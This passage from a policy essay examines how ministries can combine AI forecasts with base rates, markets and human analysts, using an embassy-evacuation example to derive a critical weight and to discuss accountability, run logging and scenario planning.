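For a ministry, AI's effect on the group's forecast may matter more than its effect on individual forecasts. Spiro describes AI as a single authoritative source that many forecasters consult privately. When Schoenegger and colleagues excluded the Bitcoin question from their trial results, the median forecast of the people with the poor assistant had nearly twice the error of the control group's median (0.28 against 0.15), although the assistant's users were individually more accurate on average. Their large mistakes had shrunk, but the assistant had apparently pushed many of them in the same direction. The result reversed when the researchers included the Bitcoin question, so they drew no firm conclusion.

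IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition was a much larger test, though its machines were statistical models that extended past trends, not language models. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) reports on one entry, SAGE. Paid online workers, 1,085 in all, forecast 398 questions in 2019. About half of the workers used SAGE, and the other half used a comparison platform without machine forecasts. SAGE's best method had a Brier score of 0.307, compared with 0.340 for the comparison group's best, on a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2.

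Little of that improvement came from adding machine forecasts to the final average. A better way of combining people's forecasts accounted for about 31% of it, and including SAGE's own forecasters brought the total to 97%. Some of those forecasters had seen the models' predictions, but including them also doubled the number of people in the pool. Seeing the models' predictions helped skilled individual forecasters but not average ones. Earlier research suggested that people are less averse to models they can adjust, so Benjamin and colleagues let some participants do this, but those participants seldom did.

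### When to add a model or a second person

A person and a machine working together can forecast worse than the machine alone. In the start-up tournament described in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, combining the best human's forecasts with the best model's did not improve on the model's own. However, the researchers combined the forecasts after both had been made, so discussion between the person and the model might have helped.

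But a forecaster that is less accurate than the market can still improve on it when the two are combined. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, worked out how much weight such a forecaster deserves, and tested this on 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. If g is the existing forecast, f is the language model's and y is the outcome, the combined forecast is

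g + λ(f − g), and the best λ is −E[(f − g)(g − y)] / E[(f − g)²].

The weight given to the model's difference from the existing forecast, λ, is positive if the model tends to be lower when that forecast is too high and higher when it is too low. With a market forecast of 70%, a model forecast of 55% and λ = 0.2, the combined forecast is 67%. If the model's differences from the market are unrelated to the market's errors, λ is zero and the model does not improve the forecast.

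The best language model in the study had a Brier score 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts. Adding the models' forecasts still improved the existing ones by 3.35%, with larger corrections where a market or crowd had few participants. These were open models without search, so current systems might add more. When Tiwari and colleagues showed a model the existing forecast first, the benefit it could add fell by about half. An agency should therefore get the machine's forecast before telling it what the analysts think. For the same reason, having analysts write down their own forecasts before they see the machine's would be sensible.

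Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, propose a rule for when to call in a second person. One person and an AI answer a yes-or-no question independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. Suppose each is right 70% of the time and they make independent errors. The rule then gives the right answer with probability

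0.7 × 0.7 + (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) × 0.7 = 78.4%,

which is the same as a majority vote of three people. It needs only 1.42 people on average, while the vote needs 2.42 even if the third person votes only to break a tie. In six existing datasets, two of them on geopolitical forecasting, Berger and colleagues found that the rule saved 28 to 44% of the human effort and was up to ten percentage points more accurate than the vote.

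The rule's weakness is that checking stops when the AI and the first person agree. If they always made the same mistakes, nobody would call the second person, and accuracy would stay at 70%. An analyst and an AI that rely on the same articles may make nearly the same mistakes. The rule also doesn't account for differences on the same side of 50%. An analyst's forecast of 8% and a machine's forecast of 30% both count as "no", but a minister might respond to those two risks very differently.

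### Lost practice and lost discussion

All these experiments tested people who still made their own judgements. If analysts spend years approving a machine's forecasts, they may lose the ability to tell when one is wrong. Suppose a system makes 1,000 forecasts a year, of which 20 are badly wrong. Analysts who practise forecasting might catch ten of those, while analysts who only review the machine's work might catch two. The system's average score would be about the same, so nobody would notice the loss until a serious mistake got through. New recruits are at greater risk because they might never learn the skill. The effect has not been measured, but the concern is reasonable, and an agency can guard against it with little extra work by having analysts forecast a random tenth of questions without the machine and scoring the results.

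Forecasting together also has benefits beyond the forecast itself. Harford compares asking a machine for a forecast to asking it for an essay, which may be excellent but leaves the user without the benefit of having thought it through. A scenario exercise brings experts and decision-makers together to discuss possible futures. For example, a diplomat and a general who both give war a 30% chance might discover that the diplomat expects talks to fail and the general expects an accident at sea. If a machine supplies the 30%, they may never have that conversation. Harford also cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation.

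The best reply is that forecasts that are easy to produce could lead analysts to think more. An analyst who expects a blockade can ask how the risk changes if a key ally stays neutral, if the rival's fuel runs short, or if a trusted source is lying. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that finished reports usually leave out the alternative explanations an analyst considered, and that AI makes it practical to carry out and record every step. This could make analysis better than before AI. But SAGE's participants rarely adjusted the models even when they could, so an agency can't assume analysts will run dozens of tests when one answer is enough to finish the report. It would have to ask for the tests and give analysts time to discuss them.

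### Who answers for an 8%

Suppose an AI forecaster gives an 8% chance of an attack on an embassy, the minister leaves the staff in place, and the attack comes. The attack alone doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. If evacuating would have done less than 8% as much harm as it would have prevented in an attack, the minister misused a good forecast. If it would have done more, leaving the staff in place was reasonable despite the outcome. The agency should answer for how it produced the forecast, and the minister for weighing the risk of an attack against the harm of evacuating.

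Officials may instead choose whatever is easiest to defend. Suppose an official would receive two units of blame for wrongly following the machine and ten for wrongly overruling it. If either the official or the machine is right, but not both, the official minimises expected blame by overruling the machine only when at least 83% sure that it is wrong. A capable official who was 70% sure would follow the machine. This would look like automation bias, even though the official had checked the forecast and disbelieved it.

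The pressure to follow a forecast is probably greatest when it gives a low probability. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. A minister who does nothing after an 8% forecast of an attack can cite the forecast and say they did nothing reckless, but one who overrules it and orders a costly evacuation has neither defence if the attack never comes.

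Overruling a machine can also be a fatal mistake. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Requiring a human to make the final decision would not have saved the airliner. Kahn and colleagues also argue that if standing procedures tell staff to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies, the cause of any resulting error lies with the senior people responsible for those procedures, not with the operator.

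Suppliers may try to avoid responsibility by warning that AI makes mistakes. According to *Healthy skepticism in AI*, a German court in 2026 held Google liable for false AI answers and rejected its argument that users knew not to trust them blindly, because nothing in the answer showed that it was unreliable. The case concerned a search engine, and a defence contract could allocate liability differently. But a government that accepts a general disclaimer from its supplier should expect to be held responsible for the system's errors.

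Investigators need to know what each person believed before the outcome was known in order to assign responsibility for a decision. An agency can record the analyst's forecast before showing them the machine's, then the reasons for following or overruling the machine's forecast, and finally the minister's reasons for acting. If the analyst's forecast was 25%, the machine's was 8% and the briefing included only the machine's, investigators can ask who left out the analyst's.

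## How much weight to give an AI forecast in a decision

When an AI forecast differs from what past cases suggest, an official has to decide how far to move towards it. The official can express this as a weight between 0 and 1, and often needs to know only whether the weight is above or below a certain value.

### Working through one decision

Suppose a ministry can evacuate an embassy at a cost of 10, which avoids a loss of 100 if an attack comes. Evacuating pays if the chance of an attack is above 10%. Attacks followed in 4% of comparable cases, and an AI forecaster gives 15%. If the ministry averages the two in log-odds, with weight w on the AI, its estimate p is given by

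logit(p) = (1 − w) × logit(4%) + w × logit(15%).

With w = 0.5 the estimate is 7.9%, and the staff stay. With w = 0.7 it is 10.3%, and they leave. The choice changes at

w = (logit(10%) − logit(4%)) / (logit(15%) − logit(4%)) = 0.98 / 1.44 = 0.68.

The official therefore doesn't need to decide whether w is 0.3 or 0.5, since the staff stay in either case. Someone who finds w too abstract can think about odds instead. The AI's forecast implies that the particular facts of this case multiply the odds of an attack by 4.2. Evacuating is the better choice if the true multiplier is at least 2.7.

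The critical weight depends heavily on the two inputs.

| Base rate | AI forecast | Evacuate if w is above |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 15% | 0.68 |
| 4% | 12% | 0.83 |
| 4% | 25% | 0.47 |
| 2% | 15% | 0.79 |
| 7% | 15% | 0.46 |
| 4% | 9% | no weight is enough |

Analysts can easily disagree about whether the base rate is 2% or 7%, because it depends on which past cases they count as comparable. Resolving that disagreement may matter more than choosing w, the weight on the AI forecast. How much of the loss the precaution would prevent may also matter more than w. If evacuating would avoid only half the loss, it would be justified only at probabilities above 20%, so a 15% forecast wouldn't justify it even if analysts trusted the forecast completely.

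The method of averaging matters too. A plain average of 4% and the AI's 15% passes 10% when the AI's weight is 0.55. Plain averaging suits an official who thinks the AI is either right or has found nothing useful, in which case the weight is the chance that the AI is right. Averaging log-odds suits an official who thinks the AI has found real evidence but may overstate its strength. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), plain averaging beat log-odds averaging for pairs of older models, with Brier scores in one group of 0.147 and 0.167 respectively (lower is better). However, those pairs did not include a base rate.

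*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) shows that any weighted average of forecasts is suboptimal, because it underuses the evidence that forecasters don't share. Others extremize for the same reason, moving the average further from the base rate. The objection is weaker when a government averages an AI forecast with a base rate, because the AI has usually taken a base rate into account already, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that averaging suits forecasts whose evidence overlaps.

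When two options have similar expected results, a long argument about which to choose is not worthwhile. At w = 0.7, evacuating improves the expected result by only 0.3, and at w = 0.5, an unnecessary evacuation makes the result 2.1 worse.

### Evidence that should change the weight

The best guide is the AI's record on similar questions, from which an agency can calculate the weight that would have produced the smallest error. That weight depends on what the agency would use without the AI. *AIA Forecaster* reports that, when its system was averaged with market prices, the best weight for the system was 0.87 on ForecastBench's market questions (95% interval 0.42 to 1.00) and 0.33 on questions from busier markets (0.12 to 0.47). On the questions from busier markets, the system was less accurate than the market prices, but the combination was more accurate than either.

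Other studies support much lower weights. Tiwari and colleagues found that the best weight for their models, which could not search, fell from 0.20 on the questions with the fewest traders or forecasters to 0.03 on those with the most. Douven compared models with the market price on the date their training ended, and the models' Brier scores were 1.6 to 2.6 times as high as the market's. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) gave recent models search results but hid the market price. All the models were less accurate than the market, and combining their forecasts with the market's, at a weight of 0.5 or even 0.2, was slightly less accurate than using the market's alone.

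If a busy market covers the event, then, an official should start from the market price and adjust it only slightly. The embassy case is different because the 4% base rate reflects nothing specific to this embassy. A good AI forecaster should get much more weight against a base rate than against a market, and a weight above 0.68 is plausible on a question that resolves within months.

An AI forecaster's record has to be long enough to be useful. Tiwari and colleagues' method gives the AI no weight until 150 questions have resolved. After that, it estimates a weight for each type of question. When 50 questions of a type have resolved, it relies equally on that estimate and the overall one. Few ministries have 50 resolved questions on a subject such as embassy attacks. Records also go out of date. Hughes and colleagues cite a study in which 91% of machine-learning models became less accurate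 over time, as new data differed increasingly from their training data. When a supplier replaces its model, the agency should treat the old model's record as weak evidence about the new model.

The weight should be lower for distant events, but nobody has measured by how much. Tetlock's nuclear specialists kept their accuracy over long periods better than forecasters of border changes did, so it seems reasonable to reduce the weight less for technical questions than for political ones. An official who can't defend a particular weight can still use the critical value. A decision about 2040 should not rest on the AI if it requires w above 0.9, and may not need a precise weight if it requires only 0.1.

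Agreement among models that read the same articles should raise the weight only slightly, because their effective number of forecasters is low.

If a government suspects that an AI forecast has been manipulated, it should get a new forecast as well as give the AI less weight. Suppose the AI gives 15% using the open web but 8% using only verified sources. At 8%, evacuating would not be justified however much weight the AI gets relative to the base rate. But giving the AI less weight is not always the cautious choice. If the base rate were 15% and the AI gave 4%, doing so would strengthen the case for evacuating.

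Finally, the official has to check what the forecast assumes about the government's own actions. Suppose the AI's 15% forecast assumes an even chance that the government will evacuate the embassy, which would remove the risk. The forecast then implies a 30% chance of an attack if the staff stay. The official needs this second figure, which lowers the critical weight from 0.68 to 0.42. The base rate may need the same correction if some of the past embassies were evacuated in time.

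### Safeguards

Before anyone sees a forecast, officials should settle the question and the probability at which they would act. Otherwise someone who dislikes the answer can change either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* recommends that the officials who will use the forecasts help write the questions, and that the results go into briefings they already receive. In a discussion covered by Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026), Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute similarly said that researchers should start from questions policymakers care about. The evidence for this safeguard is mostly officials' complaints about accurate answers to useless questions, not experiments.

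There is better evidence for logging every run. In the *AIA Forecaster* tests, a single forecast had an average Brier score of 0.118, and averaging ten forecasts improved it modestly to 0.114. But in the embassy case, a run at 12% would put the critical weight at 0.83 and a run at 20% would put it at 0.55, so an official who could choose between the two runs could determine the decision.

The log should also include the pages the AI read. Tao and colleagues recorded what four commercial search services returned for 150 open questions every two days. When they repeated the searches after the questions had been resolved, using date filters, the results nearly revealed the outcome for up to 92% of the questions. An agency that saved only its questions and probabilities therefore could not fairly rerun the questions later. The log should also name the search service, because switching services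 changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the models tested.

An agency can measure how much weight its staff give to AI forecasts by recording their own estimates before they see the AI's. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the usual experimental design, in which a person makes a prediction, receives AI advice and then makes a final decision. If an analyst starts at 5%, sees the AI's 15% and settles on 9%, the implied weight is 0.52 on the log-odds scale. In a study of pathologists, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), the average weight was 0.51. The pathologists moved towards the AI's suggestion whether or not it was better than their own estimate, and time pressure seemed to strengthen the effect. An official with the same habit would move about halfway towards an AI forecast whether the forecaster was good or bad.

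It is less certain that writing down an answer first protects people from bad advice. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites earlier research in which people who had already made a decision were less likely to follow wrong AI advice. In its own experiment, however, some participants decided first and then read an explanation of why the AI's choice was better than theirs. They relied on wrong advice about as much as people who saw an ordinary explanation without deciding first. An agency should therefore ask analysts for their reasons as well as a number before showing them a persuasive argument from the AI.

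The test by Aitchison and colleagues gives some support to keeping several dissimilar models. The reason to keep a human panel too is that people and machines make different mistakes. Berger and colleagues cite research showing that people's decisions resemble one another's more than they resemble a machine's. But they also cite a review that found people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone. An agency should score the panel, the AI and the combination separately, and drop the combination if it doesn't help. Because human panels are slow and expensive, it could reserve them for a random sample of questions and for decisions close to the critical weight.

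An agency can test whether forecasts improve its decisions by withholding some forecasts at random and comparing the results. If forecasts raised the share of good decisions from 70% to 80%, the agency would need about 290 decisions with forecasts and 290 without to have a good chance of detecting the improvement. If they raised it only to 75%, it would need about 1,250 in each group. An agency could collect that many decisions about travel warnings or routine assessments, but not about wars. Because withholding a correct warning can do harm, the agency should release any forecast above an agreed danger level and run the test on the rest.

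Irreversible actions deserve a stricter approval rule. Berger and colleagues draw on a theory of organisations that compares requiring two people's approval with requiring only one. A government faces the same choice when a person and an AI both assess possible threats. Suppose 40 of 1,000 situations are real threats, and the person and the AI each flag 80% of real threats and 10% of harmless situations, with independent errors. If the government acts only when both flag a situation, it will on average act on about 10 harmless situations and miss about 14 real threats. Acting when either one flags a situation reduces the missed threats to about 2 but raises the number of harmless situations acted on to about 182.

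| Rule for acting | Real threats caught (of 40) | False alarms (of 960) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alone | 32 | 96 |
| Either the person or the AI | 38 | 182 |
| Both the person and the AI | 26 | 10 |

A warning from either the analyst or the AI is enough to justify small, reversible steps, such as moving a satellite or calling an ambassador. A pre-emptive strike should require warnings from both, because a false alarm could start a war. But requiring both misses 14 of the 40 threats, and failing to act can also have irreversible consequences. Combining the two helps less if they make the same mistakes, and an analyst who has already seen the AI's answer is no longer an independent check. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official on the Harvard panel, wanted prediction to take her "up to the point of decision" but wanted a human to remain responsible for what followed.

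### What official and expert studies recommend

Published recommendations agree that AI should inform analysts and leave the judgement to people, but they emphasise different problems. Hughes and colleagues focus on how forecasts reach ministers. They recommend standard wording to describe the limits of AI, training for analysts and decision-makers, and short expert briefings just before important meetings. They also want a formal accreditation programme for AI systems, with each agency responsible for checking that a system suits a particular task.

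These proposals came partly from an exercise in which 16 senior British officials considered fictional AI findings about election security. The officials with technical knowledge led the discussion, and others struggled to take part. One said afterwards, "I know so little about AI", and did not feel confident enough to decide. Briefings would address this lack of knowledge.

They also propose that analysts reduce a model's technical details to two measures, accuracy and consistency, and then to a single confidence rating. This is riskier because one rating, though easy for ministers to absorb, could hide why confidence is low. A minister might plan flexibly if a forecast is doubtful because it looks 15 years ahead, but should order an investigation if it is doubtful because someone may have planted false news. A system can also give consistent forecasts that are wrong.

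Balakrishnan and colleagues focus on building better tools. They want different suppliers and agencies to develop models with different methods and data, each with a "system card" listing its assumptions and limits. Developers would keep retraining and reweighting the models. They write that the models in this phase need to be thought-provoking rather than accurate. Such models may suit brainstorming, but an official could not sensibly decide how much weight to give their probabilities.

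One proposed test is whether a model could have predicted Pearl Harbor, the 9/11 attacks or the Arab Spring from what analysts knew beforehand. This test wouldn't work on a modern language model, because its training data would include accounts of these events.

If a government accredits only one or two AI systems, its agencies may all make the same mistakes, but using a wider variety costs more. Balakrishnan and colleagues estimate that managing their suite of models could take 1,200 to 1,300 people and $240 million to $460 million a year, a rough figure based on the staffing of US military space organisations. A single AI forecast costs almost nothing by comparison, and most of the expense is in finding out how far to trust it.

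*Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) argues for aligning forecasting with the structured techniques that analysts already use to organise evidence and test their reasoning. Brookings' *Uncomfortable ground truths* warns that senior leaders may rely too heavily on AI predictions of social behaviour without understanding their limits. Neither Hughes and colleagues nor Balakrishnan and colleagues gives a rule for how far a forecast should move an official's estimate. Calculating the critical weight would fill part of that gap, and an analyst could report it in one sentence of a briefing.

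### Planning without probabilities

A government can also choose policies that work tolerably well in several different futures, without estimating how likely each one is. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British departments five scenarios for this purpose. They range from "Slow Burn", in which AI progress slows and causes less disruption than expected, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and systems that do not act as intended pose severe risks. The office deliberately gives no likelihoods, and argues that collecting more data or calculating probabilities cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty.

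The office developed the original scenarios in 2023. It identified five important uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and how far countries would cooperate, and defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent or implausible ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition rewrote the evidence and added job losses as a sixth uncertainty.

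Departments test a policy by asking how it would perform in each scenario. For example, a plan to buy all government AI from a few foreign suppliers might work in "Augmented Growth", where countries cooperate and security is strong, but it could leave Britain exposed in "Transformation Economy", where cooperation is weak and most profits go overseas. The scenarios leave out any British policy response, so a department can add its own and compare the results. This also avoids a problem with forecasts, which may rest on an unstated assumption that the government will act.

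Thinking about several futures can lead officials to better options. In the embassy example, suppose the ministry could also send most of the staff home at a cost of 3, which would reduce the loss in an attack from 100 to 40. The table gives the expected cost of each option.

| Chance of an attack | Everyone stays | Most staff leave | Everyone leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (base rate) | 4.0 | 4.6 | 10 |
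| 7.9% (w = 0.5) | 7.9 | 6.2 | 10 |
| 15% (AI forecast) | 15.0 | 9.0 | 10 |

Sending most of the staff home is the best option for any w above 0.16, and at lower weights it costs at most 0.6 more than keeping everyone there, so the ministry no longer has to decide whether w exceeds 0.68. Scenario planning is most useful when officials can find an option like this, when they can't list all the possible outcomes, or when small changes in their assumptions greatly change the probabilities.

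Planning without probabilities works poorly when there is no cheap compromise. Suppose a ministry can only evacuate an embassy fully or not at all, and evacuation costs 10 while an attack would mean a loss of 100. If the ministry always acts to avoid the worst outcome, it will evacuate even if the chance of an attack is one in a million. Applying this rule to 50 embassies, each with a 1% risk, it would spend 500 to avoid an expected loss of 50. It also couldn't decide which embassies to protect first without some sense of how likely an attack on each one was.

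Choosing scenarios also involves rough judgements of probability, such as which combinations to remove as "implausible", but nobody can score these judgements as they could a forecast. Scenarios may depend on AI too. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025) surveyed 167 foresight experts in 55 countries and found that most already use AI in their work and consider it useful for developing scenarios. If several departments use similar models to develop scenarios, those scenarios may all leave out the same possibility.

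Governments can use forecasts and scenarios together. IAPS's *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* reports on a think tank's workshop on whether the US government would lead the first project to build an AI that speeds up AI research tenfold. Assuming such a system first appears in the United States by 2035, participants put the chance of a government-led project at 34% on average, with a 90% interval of 11 to 61%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the subject experts 40%. The report concludes that policymakers should prepare for both a government-led project and a purely private one. The forecast can also help them decide how much to prepare. A measure worth taking if the chance is above 10% is justified even at the bottom of the interval, but the forecast doesn't settle whether to adopt one worth taking only above 40%.

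AI forecasters could also estimate how likely early indicators of each scenario are to appear within the next year, which would help a department decide when to revise its plans.

### The cost of ignoring a forecast

An official who ignores a forecast gives it a weight of zero, which needs as much justification as any other weight. Suppose the ministry faces 100 cases like the embassy. If the AI's 15% is right and the ministry ignores it, 15 attacks cost 1,500, while evacuating every embassy would have cost 1,000. If the base rate of 4% is right and the ministry follows the AI, it spends 1,000 to avoid losses of 400. The first mistake costs a net 500 and the second a net 600, so neither is clearly safer.

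fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* notes that policymakers often ignore predictions, and quotes a report's conclusion that forecasting methods have improved so much that "it would be irresponsible to ignore them". The same report recommends care and continuous evaluation. Its argument has grown stronger as AI forecasters have improved.

Officials may also hold AI to a higher standard than their other sources. In Hughes and colleagues' exercise, officials examined AI findings much more closely than they typically examine other intelligence. Some extra scrutiny makes sense for a new kind of source, but the alternative is often a quick human judgement with no record, and Friedman's study of NATO officials showed that such judgements can be poor. If officials demanded a record from the AI but not from the adviser who overrules it, they would favour the adviser even when the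 adviser is less accurate.

The best argument for caution is that an AI can repeat the same mistake across many decisions. If one flawed system made all 100 of the ministry's forecasts, all 100 evacuations could be unnecessary, whereas 100 ambassadors would probably make different mistakes. Where the threat allows, the ministry can limit this danger by evacuating a few embassies first and comparing the AI's forecasts with what happens at the others.
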